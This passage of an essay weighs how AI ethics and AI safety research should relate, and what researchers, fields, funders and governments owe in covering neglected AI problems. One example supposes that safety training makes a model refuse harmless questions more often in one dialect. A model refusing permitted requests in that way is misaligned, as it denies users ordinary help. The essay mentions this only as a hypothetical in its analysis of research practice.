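| Critical bridging | Map the disagreements and work together on particular problems | Joint tests, standards and research | Weak compromises that help companies look responsible |

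Many defenders of specialisation want compartmentalised coexistence, in which one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh object that nobody then studies how the two interact. Suppose one team checks that a model treats dialects equally, and another then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. If the new training makes the model refuse harmless questions more often in one dialect, both teams may have done their jobs well and still missed the fault.

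They therefore prefer critical bridging, in which the fields connect on particular problems without trying to merge their communities or reconcile their philosophies. Researchers might hold structured debates, attack the same model together to find its weaknesses, or design tests that both fields accept. This is more modest than asking either field to cover the other's subject, and it is consistent with the refrigerants case, where ozone experts dealt with the one climate problem their treaty had helped create.

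Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show where the fields' subjects overlap, but not that joint work solves more problems. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to joint teams and to pairs of separate teams, allowing each the same number of hours, and comparing the faults they find. Bridging the fields takes time, and researchers who move away from their earlier work are cited less. Coexistence may be the better choice for subjects that hardly interact.

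Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that they may underrate confrontation, since a compromise can weaken rules or let a company hide behind the language of ethics or safety. In its blunt reply to the pause letter, DAIR at least told readers about exploited workers, whom the letter had left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also have no method yet for cases in which the two fields recommend incompatible remedies, such as releasing a model and keeping it secret. Discussion may clarify the choice, but someone with authority still has to make it.

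Bristow and colleagues doubt that there are only two sides. People who agree about extinction can disagree about open models, the power of AI companies or whether anyone can measure intelligence. Political scientists have found that conflict tends to get worse when people's views on separate questions divide them into the same two blocs. When views don't line up this way, each side has more "surprising validators", people it trusts who agree with the other side about something. Narayanan is an example, since readers who share his doubts about existential risk may pay attention when he and Kapoor write that policymakers are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks.

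Bristow and colleagues also find that the two communities support many of the same policies and agree that technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously. Their account is more accurate than one that divides researchers into two camps, but it can make the split look smaller than it is, because people with mixed views may still publish, hire and review almost entirely within one field.

### Does the duty run both ways?

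If AI safety researchers must cover bias because AI causes it, AI ethicists must cover loss of control for the same reason, but few people ask for both. An ethicist might answer that bias is real and loss of control is speculative. That is a claim about the size of the risks, so a safety researcher who thinks bias is a comparatively small problem could use the same kind of claim to ignore it.

A person's role and resources are better reasons than their field to expect more of them. Someone who helps build a system has a greater duty to prevent the harm it does than someone who only studies it, and someone with a large budget can do more than someone without one. Both reasons often apply to safety researchers at AI companies, but they apply equally to an ethicist at OpenAI and much less to a safety theorist at a small university.

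AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, goes some way towards treating the two fields' concerns alike. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) states that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like general abilities) the sole focus. It is also willing to borrow forecasting methods, provided that questions of justice and rights aren't neglected in favour of numbers. Its own work is on present and near-future problems, such as discrimination and election misinformation.

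Loi and colleagues think that work on present harms and research on long-term risks could inform each other, but that longtermism prevents this. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any harm to people today. They think this makes serious discussion impossible, because the longtermist method always gives the same answer.

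The expected death toll is very large even without longtermism. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Rejecting that conclusion requires disputing either the 1% or the practice of multiplying probabilities by deaths. Loi and colleagues dispute both. They point out that the probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and argue that no sum of benefits can outweigh a violation of basic rights.

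The first point is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. Loi and colleagues also speculate that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from coordinating and so leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They may be right, but nobody has observed frequencies for that chain of events either.

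Some ethicists want their field to look further ahead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), Lazar answers critics who say that such work feeds hype and rests on unreliable predictions. He would limit it to futures that people can understand reasonably well from current knowledge of AI and society. An ethicist could follow this advice by studying who should be liable when an AI agent breaks into a company's network, without learning how to contain the agent.

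Fields well outside AI can also be expected to cover its problems. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a 2026 preprint, outlines three broad scenarios for AI and argues that climate researchers should prepare for several possible futures. Possible responses include changing how they communicate their work or train graduate students, and working with AI safety researchers, but the preprint doesn't recommend any single one.

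It is reasonable to ask climate researchers to plan for AI's effects on their own field. A professor who takes on a doctoral student now should consider which parts of the work software will do in five years. Asking climate researchers to help prevent AI from escaping human control would be much more demanding, and few of them would know how. Similarly, AI safety researchers should know how much electricity their experiments use, but they don't have to study ice sheets.

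### What researchers owe

Researchers shouldn't make another field's problems worse in ways they could reasonably foresee. Someone who trains a model to avoid toxic language should check whether it still understands minority dialects, and an ethicist who calls for more openness should ask how an attacker could use the published details. This duty can only extend to harms that people already know about or that a quick conversation with a specialist would reveal, because a researcher who had to rule out every side effect would never finish. If the other field warns of such a harm, the researcher should check for it, but the other field shouldn't get a veto over the work.

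Researchers also shouldn't claim to have covered what they haven't. If they tested a safeguard only in English, their paper should say so, and a company shouldn't call a model "safe" just because it passed tests for weapons and hacking. Critics can fairly say that few people read caveats and that papers that make modest claims attract less attention. But someone who wants to use the safeguard in Bengali often has no other way to find out that nobody tested it in that language.

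When researchers find a problem outside their own subject, they should tell someone who can deal with it. They can do this by email, without changing fields. Reporting can be risky, though, because details of a fault may help an attacker, and employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. Security engineers have a partial solution. Google's Project Zero, for example, reports flaws privately and normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix them before publishing. AI researchers could do something similar, but a private report achieves little if no one who receives it considers the problem theirs.

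### What fields owe

Unlike a single researcher, a field can create a journal or change what counts as a good paper. Fields should give people who work on shared problems somewhere to publish and reviewers who understand the work. In the example of the ten researchers, moving to the neglected problem was worthwhile only if a solution there received most of the usual credit. Reviewers and hiring committees largely decide whether it does.

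Such reviewers could also help each field use the other's methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that AI ethicists often involve affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of language models, a method the two did not find in AI ethics. A reviewer who knew both fields could suggest interviewing users after a safety test, or reading a model's reasoning to see why it rejected a job applicant.

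When people say that a field rewards something, they mostly mean that its conference organisers, editors and heads of doctoral programmes reward it. These people can act, which is a reply to the objection that a field can't owe anything because it has no leader to make promises or take the blame.

A more serious worry is that a new venue may become another small specialism with its own jargon. People already speak of "sociotechnical AI safety", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who are sympathetic to it, say it is unclear what the term means in practice or how it differs from existing safety work. Special issues and joint reviewing in existing journals might avoid this problem and would cost less than starting another conference.

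### What funders and governments owe

Researchers can't be responsible for covering every problem, because none can survey the full range or pay others to work on the neglected ones. Governments and large funders can do both, at least in part. They owe the public some assurance that people are working on each serious problem, even if no single institution covers them all.

A small private foundation can fairly claim the same freedom as researchers to choose a cause. But Loi and colleagues report that Coefficient Giving has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and a funder of that size influences what young researchers choose to study. It needn't pay for AI ethics, but it should be open about what it leaves out, so that others don't assume it covers the whole subject.

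In the case of governments, the best objection is that they often ignore problems even after experts have told them exactly what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemics. In 2019 a panel convened by the WHO and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made since the 2009 flu pandemic.

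Preparation would cost $16 billion a year, at $2 for each of 8 billion people. Five per cent of the world economy in 2019 was more than $4 trillion. Counting only the money, preparation would have paid for itself if it had lowered the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. The experts had done their work, but voters tend to reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it.

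AI could go the same way, and persuading more researchers to change subject wouldn't help if nobody acted on their findings. Governments also have political reasons to avoid some problems, as the British and American institutes' retreat from bias suggests. That is a reason to have several independent funders and regulators, so that if one drops a problem, another can still support work on it.
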